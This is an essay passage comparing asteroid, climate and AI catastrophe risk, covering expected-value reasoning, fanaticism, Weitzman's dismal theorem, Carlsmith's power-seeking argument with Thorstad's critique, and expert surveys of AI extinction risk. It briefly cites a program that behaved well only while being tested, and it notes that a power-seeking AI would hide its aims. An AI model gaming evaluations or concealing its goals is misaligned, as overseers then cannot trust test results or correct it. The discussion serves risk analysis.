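The chance of an impact rose and then fell sharply, although the asteroid never changed course. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) explains why. Astronomers knew only a range of places the asteroid might be in 2032. Suppose that range was a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with every position equally likely and the Earth somewhere on it. The chance of an impact would be 1%. If better measurements cut the line to a third of its length and the Earth was still on it, the chance would rise to 3%. If the next measurements shortened the line so that it missed the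 Earth, the chance would fall to zero.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, notifies the UN when an object larger than about 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The threshold is low because waiting until an impact was likely could waste years needed for tracking or deflection. Because the threshold is fixed, the decision to notify does not depend on how alarming officials find a particular asteroid. The network had never used the threshold before this asteroid. According to the minutes of a February 2025 meeting, an asteroid this size reaches a 1% chance about once in 50 years (IAWN, 2025). If the chance had reached 10%, the network would have issued another notice and officials would have considered planning for an impact.

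National space agencies coordinate possible missions through a separate body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group. The asteroid exceeded the group's threshold for considering action, which is a 1% chance of impact and a size of 50 meters. The group met twice and decided to wait. Astronomers could keep observing the asteroid until April or May, so waiting would use up a few months of the nearly eight years available.

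Waiting proved worthwhile. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the remaining chance of hitting the Earth at 1 in 26,000. A 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon remained until NASA (2026) used two James Webb Space Telescope observations from February 2026 to exclude it. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) says that the asteroid will pass more than 20,000 km from the Moon. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the new orbit also excludes any collision with the Earth in the next 100 years.

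Nobody mounted an all-out response to a 3.1% chance of impact. This shows that the right response to a probability depends partly on how soon better information will arrive. When a few weeks of observation will probably settle the question, the sensible first step is to keep observing. The example does not refute Wagner and Weitzman, whose asteroid was far more destructive. They also pointed out that three decades of research had not made estimates of climate sensitivity more precise, so waiting for better information was a much worse plan for the climate.

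Waiting could have been dangerous in the asteroid case too. Specialists warned in early February that a significant chance of impact might remain when the asteroid faded from view, and astronomers did not expect to see it again until 2028. The NASA engineer Brent Barbee later led a study of a spacecraft that would have launched in December 2025 and reached the asteroid in early 2027. He said current technology did not allow a mission on such short notice. Russell's point about preparation time therefore applies even to an asteroid found eight years before it might hit.

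Earlier preparation might also have shortened the scare. The giant radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact soon after the discovery, according to the radar specialist Lance Benner.

### Why asteroids are an unusually easy case

Asteroids hit the Earth at a roughly known rate. Objects about 90 meters wide hit once every 2,000 years, according to NASA figures cited in an UnHerd essay. For climate, Wagner and Weitzman point out that carbon dioxide last stood at today's level more than 3 million years ago, when seas were up to 20 meters higher. That is good evidence of what warming can do, but unlike the asteroid record, it does not give the odds of the catastrophe in question, 6°C of warming.

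Advanced AI has no such record. One of Alexander's readers asked why the chance of human-level AI within 50 years should be tens of percent rather than millionths of a percent. Alexander admitted that the evidence would not satisfy a jury. He said he would start from even odds and adjust them using trends in computing, expert opinion and prediction markets. He also cited forecasts from the website Metaculus, which gave a 25% chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 23% chance that AI would be involved if one happened. Multiplying the two gives about 6%, slightly more than the chance of Wagner and Weitzman's imaginary asteroid hitting the Earth.

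In 2015, Wagner and Weitzman put the chance of robots taking over the world at "very, very small", largely because it had never happened. Russell thinks this kind of inference hardly deserves an answer. He is right that the absence of past cases is weak evidence about machines that nobody has built before. But that absence doesn't support an estimate of 6% either, and putting that estimate beside the probability of an asteroid impact makes it look better measured than it is.

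Asteroids are also easier to observe than AI systems. At least 63 observatories and other instruments tracked 2024 YR4, most of them telescopes that already existed. Testing an AI system, unlike watching an asteroid, can change the system's behavior. Alexander gives the example of a program that learned to recognize when it was being tested, behaved well during the test, and returned to its faulty behavior afterward. Researchers can still learn a great deal from tests, but a good result does not show that a system is safe in the way that a precise orbit can show that an asteroid will miss Earth.

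People may disagree about paying for a telescope to look for asteroids, but no industry would lose money if an asteroid missed Earth. Burning fossil fuels, by contrast, gives people heat, transport and jobs, so many of them lose something when governments restrict it. AI is similar to fossil fuels in this respect. Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that the general abilities that make AI agents dangerous also make them useful, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefit.

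Slowing AI down could itself lead to deaths, which have to be weighed against the deaths it would prevent. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by 1 point. With 8 billion people alive, the first would prevent 800 million expected deaths and the second 80 million. Barnett thinks a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that AI-driven medicine might otherwise have prevented. That figure is too high, since about 60 million people die each year, and even an AI that ended death would save only a little over 600 million people in a decade. Barnett's two judgments still hold with the lower figure, but they would change if AI brought much less medical progress than Barnett expects, or if it brought the same progress despite the delay.

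An asteroid is also a single object that comes from outside and arrives on a known date. Once engineers deflect it, they can stop. Wagner and Weitzman sum up the right policy as "Spend the money, solve the problem, move on." AI has no such one-time fix, because making one company's system safe does not make the next company's safe. The *UnHerd* essay adds that asteroid risk stays about the same from year to year and is easy to picture, while the risks from AI and pandemics change and are hard to grasp. If so, people may agree about the asteroid partly because it is easy to imagine.

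### Climate change and the question of a shared cause

Climate change is closer to AI in several ways. People cause it, many of them profit from it, and its harm does not arrive on a single date. The damage builds up because much of the carbon dioxide emitted this year will stay in the air for centuries. A ton emitted today contributes both to next summer's heat and to any catastrophe in 2150.

Present harm and future catastrophe therefore have the same cause. Cutting emissions reduces both, and it also improves health now by making the air cleaner. People who want to help today's victims of climate change and people who fear a catastrophe can support the same policy, so neither group has reason to call the other's concern a distraction. They can still disagree about money, since a country that builds sea walls this year has less to spend on replacing its coal plants.

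On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mocked Acemoglu's argument with a wildfire comparison, then added one from economics, Acemoglu's own field. He argued that nobody would see a 0.5% fall in the Dow yesterday as a reason to stop worrying about a future economic collapse.

A reader, Eugene Norman, objected to the climate example. Norman wrote that climate change now and climate change later are "the same thing but accelerated", but that nothing guarantees today's narrow AI will lead to superintelligence. Norman thought it would not, because nothing in the algorithms could become self-aware.

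In the first of his two replies, Alexander said that self-awareness doesn't matter. Computers already beat people at chess and Go without it, and he expected them to match people at other tasks without it too. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who likened asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander said that even if someone proved that submarines don't truly swim, a submarine could still launch a nuclear weapon.

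Alexander's second reply was that people confuse a program that does one task with the program that learned it. A formula that decides who gets parole will never play chess, but AlphaZero, a learning program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered Go and then learned chess and shogi. He expected learning programs to become steadily more general, moving from board games to video games and writing, and eventually to whole careers.

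Another reader, Souf, challenged this by asking why steady progress on existing programs should produce superintelligent AI, which Alexander had called "an entirely new class of actor". Alexander answered that human brains seem to be much like rat brains, only larger, which suggests that enough learning ability can produce a new kind of thing. He was least sure about motivation and attention, which he thought were most likely to need a breakthrough.

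Norman was right that the climate comparison assumes a link between present and future AI. That link is stronger than it was in 2021, because the AI in wide use now includes general-purpose systems that write, program and prove theorems. But it doesn't cover everything people call AI. A biased parole formula, for example, does real harm but has almost nothing to do with superintelligence, so fixing it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

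Alexander's basic point against Acemoglu holds whether or not the two problems share a cause. The shared cause matters for whether one policy can deal with both.

### Whether anything would come after

Barnett raises another difference between AI and asteroids. A large enough impact could kill everyone and leave a nearly lifeless planet, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and might build their own civilization. Barnett says this would be terrible for the 8 billion people alive but would not leave the future empty. The enormous numbers of future lives that Greaves and MacAskill count for asteroids would therefore not apply in the same way.

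Whether this works depends on what the successors would be like. If they had no experiences, their civilization might contain nobody whose life could go well or badly, which Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett answers that there is no good reason to think that only biological minds can have moral value. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, worries that the successors might waste the future or fill it with suffering. People who care how the future goes, not only whether somebody is there to see it, would still count such a replacement as a vast loss.

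The contrast with asteroids is also weaker than Barnett suggests. The impact that wiped out the dinosaurs left successors, which some 65 million years later included humans.

Even if Barnett's objection succeeds, it removes only the future lives from the calculation, and the break-even reduction for people now alive stays the same. The objection is much stronger against long delays to AI, which would do harm far beyond their financial cost if Barnett is right about medicine.

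The table sets out which features each danger has and which of the argument's premises each feature affects.

| Feature | Asteroid | Climate change | Advanced AI | Premise that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past events show how likely it is | Yes | Partly: they show the effects of warming better than the odds of 6°C | No | 1: the disaster has some probability |
| Observation can settle the question cheaply | Usually | No, estimates improve slowly | Only partly, since systems can behave differently in tests | 1: the disaster has some probability |
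| Extinction would leave no successors | Probably, if the impact were large enough | Uncertain, and 6°C need not cause extinction | Perhaps not | 2: the loss is far larger than the present harm |
| Preparation may take many years | Yes | Yes | Probably, but nobody knows how many | 3: effort can lower the probability |
| It is a single event from outside | Yes | No | No | 3: effort can lower the probability |
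| Nobody profits from the cause | Yes | No | No | 3: effort can lower the probability |
| Present harm has the same cause | No | Yes | For general-purpose systems, but not for many narrow ones | 4: effort is limited, so the two concerns compete |

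## How much weight very small or uncertain probabilities deserve

The break-even rule treats a one-in-a-trillion chance the same way as a one-in-two chance, which may not always work. Multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous number of lives can lead to absurd advice, and for some dangers nobody knows what chance to multiply by. These problems can occur separately. The chance of winning a lottery is tiny but exactly known, while nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe from AI, which may be large.

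### Pascal's mugging

In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness made belief in God a good bet. Bostrom turned this argument into a story in 2009 called *Pascal's mugging*, a name coined by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger is honest, a reward worth two trillion wallets makes handing over the wallet a good bet.

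One reply is that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promise grows. If the chance of receiving the reward falls as fast as the reward rises, no promise is big enough to make paying the mugger worthwhile. This works against muggers, who can promise a huge reward as easily as a small one. It helps less with an asteroid, because the damage it would do doesn't depend on whether anyone is trying to persuade us.

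In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, someone can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. *Fanaticism* is the view that any sure good is worth giving up for even a tiny chance of a large enough one, and a fanatic would take this gamble. Greaves and MacAskill think most people would feel free to refuse it, and they regard this as one of the most likely ways their argument about the far future could fail.

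Part of the problem with very small probabilities is that they are hard to use in practice. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, points out that at one in a sextillion (10²¹), many strange possibilities become about as likely as the one under discussion. For example, human extinction might make way for a happier species. Nobody can say whether the chance of that is higher or lower than one in a sextillion, so nobody can say which way the calculation should come out.

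The essay also mentions the *optimizer's curse*, which means that the option that looks best tends to be one whose value somebody has overestimated. Suppose a donor compares a hundred speculative programs that would each save 10 lives, using estimates that range from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The top program will appear to save about 100 lives. If the estimates were accurate to within 10%, it would appear to save 11 at most. The curse is therefore worst for the long shots whose estimates are least reliable.

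### Ignoring chances below a threshold

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He lets people choose their own threshold, within reason, and sets his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon set a much higher threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next 24 hours. Buffon observed that such men do not worry about it.

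Buffon's threshold would rule out a lot of sensible safety work. Newberry's figures for the first asteroid search imply that it cut the risk of a large impact killing people by 1 in 100,000. Buffon would have treated that reduction as zero, although it saved an expected 19,000 lives.

Monton's threshold is low enough to avoid this problem, but it has a different one. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that every $100 spent on the asteroid search lowered the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is also Monton's threshold. A taxpayer who contributed $50 could therefore ignore the effect, but the whole $71 million search lowered the risk by about 1 in 3 billion, which the rule would not allow anyone to ignore. Anyone using the rule must first decide whether to apply it to one contribution or to the whole program.

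Grouping outcomes raises the same problem. In a lottery with 10 quadrillion tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below Monton's threshold, but one ticket is certain to win. Someone who ignored each ticket separately would conclude that nobody will win. A defender of thresholds has to say how to group outcomes before applying the threshold, because the grouping can determine whether a risk counts at all.

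### What it costs to refuse long shots

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found a problem for all views that reject fanaticism, not only those that use thresholds. They imagine a long series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a much larger prize.

Suppose the first option saves 1,000 people for certain, and the next has a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Each later option has 99% of the previous option's chance of success and would save ten times as many people.

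| Step | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 98% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 10¹³ |
| 100 | 37% | 10¹⁰³ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 10¹⁰⁰³ |
| 2,750 | 1 in a trillion | 10²⁷⁵³ |

Almost everyone would choose a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people over saving 1,000 for certain. Each later step in the series offers a similar trade, a slightly lower chance of saving many more people, and each looks like a good one. But if each option is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first, even though it is a one-in-a-trillion gamble that will almost certainly save nobody.

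There are three possible responses. One is to accept the last gamble, which is fanaticism. Another is to hold that option C can be better than B, and B better than A, without C being better than A. Few philosophers want to hold this, because a person with such preferences may have no best choice. The last response is to refuse a trade at some step, which Beckstead and Thomas call *timidity*.

A threshold of one in a million illustrates timidity. The chance of success is just above the threshold at step 1,374 and, after a relative fall of 1%, just below it at step 1,375. Someone who applies this threshold must reject the second gamble to avoid that 1% fall, even if it would save a trillion times as many people as the first.

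Greaves and MacAskill, drawing on Beckstead and Thomas's work, report two further problems with timid views. These views can require extreme caution in some cases, and they can make a choice depend on things it cannot affect. Timid views commonly cap how much the total good in the universe can matter. Whether to take a gamble on Earth may then depend on how many happy people live in a galaxy that nobody from Earth will ever reach, because their happiness counts toward the cap.

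The one-in-a-trillion gamble is still unattractive, but every available view has some consequence that is hard to believe. Greaves and MacAskill conclude only tentatively that worries about fanaticism do not defeat their argument.

### Whether the real chances are tiny

The puzzle may not matter for many actual decisions. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent carefully on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. They assume that the chance of catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that the money would remove 1% of that risk, and they regard both numbers as very cautious.

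People routinely act on chances smaller than 1 in 100,000. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. If the 1 in 100,000 figure is right, a government that spends the money is acting on a chance ten times as large.

A single donor's chance of making a difference is far smaller. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that $10 billion would reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000 and that a donor gives $10,000. They put the donor's share of that reduction at one in 10 billion, but it should be one in 100 billion, because the donor gives a millionth of the total. Their figure would be correct for a total of $1 billion, the sum they use earlier in the paper.

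The slip makes little difference to the argument, because both chances are far below anything people act on in ordinary life. The closest case Greaves and MacAskill find is putting on a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which may reduce the risk of death by one in a billion. They suggest that someone who takes fanaticism seriously might accept the argument for a society but reject it for an individual.

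That division is hard to maintain. If a million people could each give $10,000 to reduce the risk by 1 in 100 billion, and each ignores so small a chance, nobody gives. Together they pass up a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk, or 80,000 expected lives among the 8 billion people alive today. The same reasoning implies that people shouldn't vote. A donor who joins a large effort can reasonably consider what the whole effort will achieve, as long as the other donors are likely to contribute.

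People who work on AI safety mostly do not rely on tiny chances. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that, when asked how likely human extinction was in the next decade, they gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%. Its own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of Americans who are in prison. A reader who works in AI safety replied that the objection still applies in another form, because a typical person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small even if the risk is not. The reader is right to focus on influence, for the same reason that the break-even rule uses the reduction in risk rather than its level.

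### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The other problem arises when nobody can measure the probability. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a result he called the *dismal theorem*, which shows that, under certain assumptions, the expected value of protecting the future from climate change is infinite, even though the worst outcomes are very unlikely.

1. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that when someone's income halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them.
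2. Warming could make people poorer without limit. Each further rise in temperature takes away another share of whatever income is left.
3. Scientists have only limited data on how severe warming could be. They are unsure of the average outcome and also of how widely outcomes could spread around it. Allowing for both kinds of doubt produces a *fat tail*, which means that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse.
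4. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is the sum, over all outcomes, of its value in that outcome multiplied by the outcome's probability. If the value rises faster than the probability falls, each worse outcome adds more to the sum than the last, and the sum has no limit.

The table illustrates the fourth step with invented numbers. With a thin tail, the probability falls to a tenth of its previous value each time income halves. With a fat tail, the probability is 10% divided by the cube of the number of halvings.

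| Times income halves | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: added to the sum | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | 10% | $0.40 | 10% | $0.40 |
| 2 | $16 | 1% | $0.16 | 1.25% | $0.20 |
| 5 | $1,024 | 0.001% | $0.01 | 0.08% | $0.82 |
| 10 | $1 million | 1 in 10 billion | $0.0001 | 0.01% | $105 |
| 20 | $1.1 trillion | 1 in 10²⁰ | almost nothing | 0.00125% | $14 million |

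When the probability of a catastrophe falls slowly as its severity rises (a fat tail), the outcomes that matter most are the ones about which least is known, so an analyst can't ignore them as they could with a thin tail. Taken literally, Weitzman's dismal theorem implies that people today should give up nearly all they have to pass a single guaranteed dollar to the future.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently fat and the value of a dollar grows without limit as income approaches zero. A society that valued money this way would spend almost everything to remove the slightest chance of ruin, whether from an asteroid or a physics experiment, and no society does this. If the value of a dollar has a limit, the sum is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can go ahead.

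Nordhaus also objected that the theorem leaves out people's ability to react. Warming takes decades, so governments could cut emissions faster if it turned out worse than expected. In his own model of the climate and the economy, he found catastrophes only when a very sensitive climate, very severe damage and a failure of policy occurred together.

Nordhaus was right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions, but putting a limit on the sum does not make the answer reliable. If income in the invented example can halve at most 10 times, the fat tail gives a total of about $160. If it can halve 20 times, the total is about $19 million. The right limit depends on how miserable human life could become, and we cannot learn that from climate data. Weitzman made much the same point when he later defended the theorem. He took its lesson to be that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can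 depend heavily on assumptions about extremes that nobody has observed, not that the result is infinite.

Writing for a general audience, Wagner and Weitzman called the problem a "Dismal Dilemma". They argued that policy should aim first to avoid the possibility of catastrophe, and that people who think fat tails don't matter should have to prove it. They recommended a carbon dioxide price of at least $40 a ton rather than unlimited spending. The $40 figure was the US government's at the time, and they were confident it was not too high.

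### How low the bar should be

Another way to act without a trustworthy probability is to lower the threshold for taking a danger seriously as the possible damage grows, a rule Price defends against *Nature*'s editors. For a danger to the whole species, Price's rough limit is 1 in 10 million, the accident rate of commercial flying.

That limit of 1 in 10 million is lenient if the aim is to keep expected deaths the same however many people are at risk. On the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, *Challenger*'s crew of seven faced an expected loss of 0.07 deaths per launch. At 1 in 10 million, a threat to 8 billion people carries an expected loss of 800 deaths. Matching *Challenger*'s figure would require a limit of 1 in 114 billion, and nobody could ever show that a new technology met it.

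This is also the usual complaint about the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before scientists have proved it. Few people object to the mild version, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version forbids any activity that might cause grave harm until someone shows it is safe.

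The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power because a reactor might melt down may burn more coal instead, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The principle rules out both sources of power, and it may also rule out going without electricity. People who find its guidance clear are usually considering only one of the risks. For AI, the neglected risk could be that a long delay would cause the loss of medical advances, as Barnett fears.

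Price accepts as reasonable the objection that a rule that takes tiny probabilities seriously could be used to stop almost anything. For example, one NASA manager asked worried engineers whether he was supposed to wait until April to launch. Price proposes relying on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He adds that the problem does not arise for AI at present, because the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny".

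Some object that nobody can measure these probabilities. Price replies that nobody had run large trials of *Challenger*'s seals in cold weather either. Risk managers normally work with rough numbers drawn from expert judgment, and the choice to do nothing also depends on a guess. This is true, but Price also concedes that the *Challenger* engineers had unusually clear expertise. They had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed the AI systems that might threaten humanity.

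### Numbers without much evidence

If an argument's probabilities rest only on expert judgment, the argument may be only as good as the numbers its author chooses. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection, and they give an example of numbers that would make their case fail. Suppose the future holds only 10¹⁴ people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk. Spending on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for mosquito nets.

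They call this combination of numbers unreasonable, while admitting that others disagree. It implies that spending $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times smaller than their own cautious estimate. No experiment has shown which figure is closer to the truth. The case for AI spending therefore depends on a judgment that some very low estimates can be ruled out, and people who have less trust in those making that judgment can reasonably give the case less weight.

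A different response is to avoid bets whose odds are unknown. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color they choose, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Mosquito nets resemble the first urn, and work to prevent extinction resembles the second, so someone with this preference might choose nets.

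Greaves and MacAskill think it is irrational to prefer known odds to unknown ones, but they also argue that this preference would not favor funding malaria nets over pandemic preparedness. They argue that someone who wants to help others should care about how uncertain the world's prospects are, not how uncertain their own contribution is. Suppose a person will receive $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls is red. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black guarantees them $100, even though the added bet has unknown odds. Similarly, humanity's chance of survival is already highly uncertain, and preparing for pandemics could reduce that uncertainty even if nobody can say how much good a particular grant will do.

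This is a good answer for people who care only about results. It will not persuade a donor who wants to know that the money did some good, and many donors to health charities want that.

### Thorstad on the case for an AI catastrophe

The estimates for AI would deserve more weight if the arguments behind them were strong. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the best-known argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in six steps. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true.

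1. By 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals, at a cost they can afford (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that want what people intend than systems that merely look good enough to use (40%).
4. Some of these faulty systems will seek power over people in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
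6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Thorstad challenges *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will pursue it. This idea supports the third and fourth steps.

Thorstad answers that an agent won't necessarily do what is useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems so indifferent to everything except power that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and merely wanting some power would not be enough.

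Thorstad does not deny that many AI systems will probably have slightly wrong goals. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He thinks the documented failures all either are similarly mild or come from very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that most goals lead to power-seeking. Thorstad finds that the leading proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, does not establish the extreme version of misalignment either.

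Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad presented this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused on moral grounds, which shows that it understood what was wrong with the plan. But Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have strong reason to hide it, so a good answer is poor evidence of how a much more capable system would act.

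The criticism also lowers the probability less than it may seem to. If it persuaded someone to cut Carlsmith's fourth step from 65% to 6.5%, the total would fall from about 5% to 0.5%. The fourth step would have to fall to about 1 in 800,000 to bring the total below Price's limit of 1 in 10 million. Showing that an argument is unproven cannot justify that much confidence in the opposite conclusion.

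Thorstad and Price both write about a burden of proof, but apply it to different claims. Thorstad says a strong claim about what AI systems will do needs a strong argument, which is a sound rule for deciding what to believe. Price's rule is about what people may safely ignore. Someone can follow both rules by doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe while still wanting researchers to study whether it could.

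### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The newest figures come from three sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports figures from a panel of AI experts. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes the forecasting website Metaculus. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports figures from an audience at Harvard. Two older studies help interpret these figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), surveyed researchers in late 2023. In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply.

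| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, March 2026 | Metaculus users | Human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause | Mean 5% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026 | Harvard audience, before the event | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median between 40% and 60% |
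| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | The same, in slightly different words | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | "Concerned" experts and "skeptical" forecasters | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |

Only some of these are estimates of extinction. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 800 million people and leave more than 7 billion alive, so the first row would have been lower if the question had been about extinction. The researchers and the Harvard audience had to consider permanent disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive.

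The answers behind these medians also varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models' agreement is little evidence of the actual risk, because they learned from what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating their answers as new evidence would count the same human opinions twice.

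Small changes in the question's wording affected the researchers' answers. One group, asked how likely a failure to control AI was to cause this outcome, gave a median of 10%. Another group, asked how likely AI was to cause it in any way, gave a median of 5%, even though the broader risk includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. A third group, asked only about the next hundred years, also gave a median of 5%. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the medians cannot all be good estimates of the risk.

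The format in which people give a probability can affect their answer far more than the wording of the question. In a public survey linked to a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events and then answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Experts' answers may be more stable than the public's, but this result is a reason not to treat anyone's "5%" as a measurement.

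Critics of the researcher survey say that its questions produced the worry it reported. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the survey's framing promotes the idea of existential risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%.

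These answers are compatible with the earlier survey. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, just as a driver can worry more about the price of fuel than about a fatal crash. O'Donovan and colleagues measured what researchers put first. Their results are useful for setting priorities but are only weak evidence of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

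AI Impacts, which ran the earlier survey, defends its methods in its *FAQ* (2025). The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who began answering finished, and researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. AI Impacts also compares its 15% response rate with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, who themselves report 7.6%. The 7.6% counts everyone who opened their survey, while the 4% counts only the 4,260 people whose answers they used. These points make it unlikely that a few alarmed researchers produced the result. They do not show that the researchers are good at forecasting, and AI Impacts says their answers are rough guesses.

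The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about the subject, which probably explains much of its high estimate. The audience was also asked a slightly different question, which mentioned AI development going unimpeded and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space.

People's estimates also seem to vary with how well they know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas might raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried might read more about them. Thorstad, however, knows instrumental convergence thoroughly and rejects it.

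In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary questions, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while subject experts gave 3%. Past accuracy would be the best way to choose between the groups, but so far they have done about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them on 38 of the tournament's predictions that had come due by mid-2025.

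The disagreement is large enough to change a donor's decision. Suppose $1 billion would remove one hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If the concerned group's estimate of 20% is right, the money would prevent 16 million expected deaths, 64 times as many as the 250,000 a good health charity could prevent with it. If the skeptical group's estimate of 0.12% is right, it would prevent 96,000, and the charity would be the better choice for people now alive. The donation would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 500 on the first estimate and by about 1 in 83,000 on the second, and a donor could take either reduction seriously without being a fanatic.

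## Whether losses in the future count for less

The break-even rule gives a death in 2126 the same weight as a death this year. But when governments compare costs and benefits in different years, they usually apply a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which a future cost or benefit counts for less than a present one. At 3%, a benefit of $103 next year is worth $100 today, and the reduction compounds each year.

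### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build the rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a country should save for its future:

*discount rate = pure time preference + growth rate × how fast extra income loses value*

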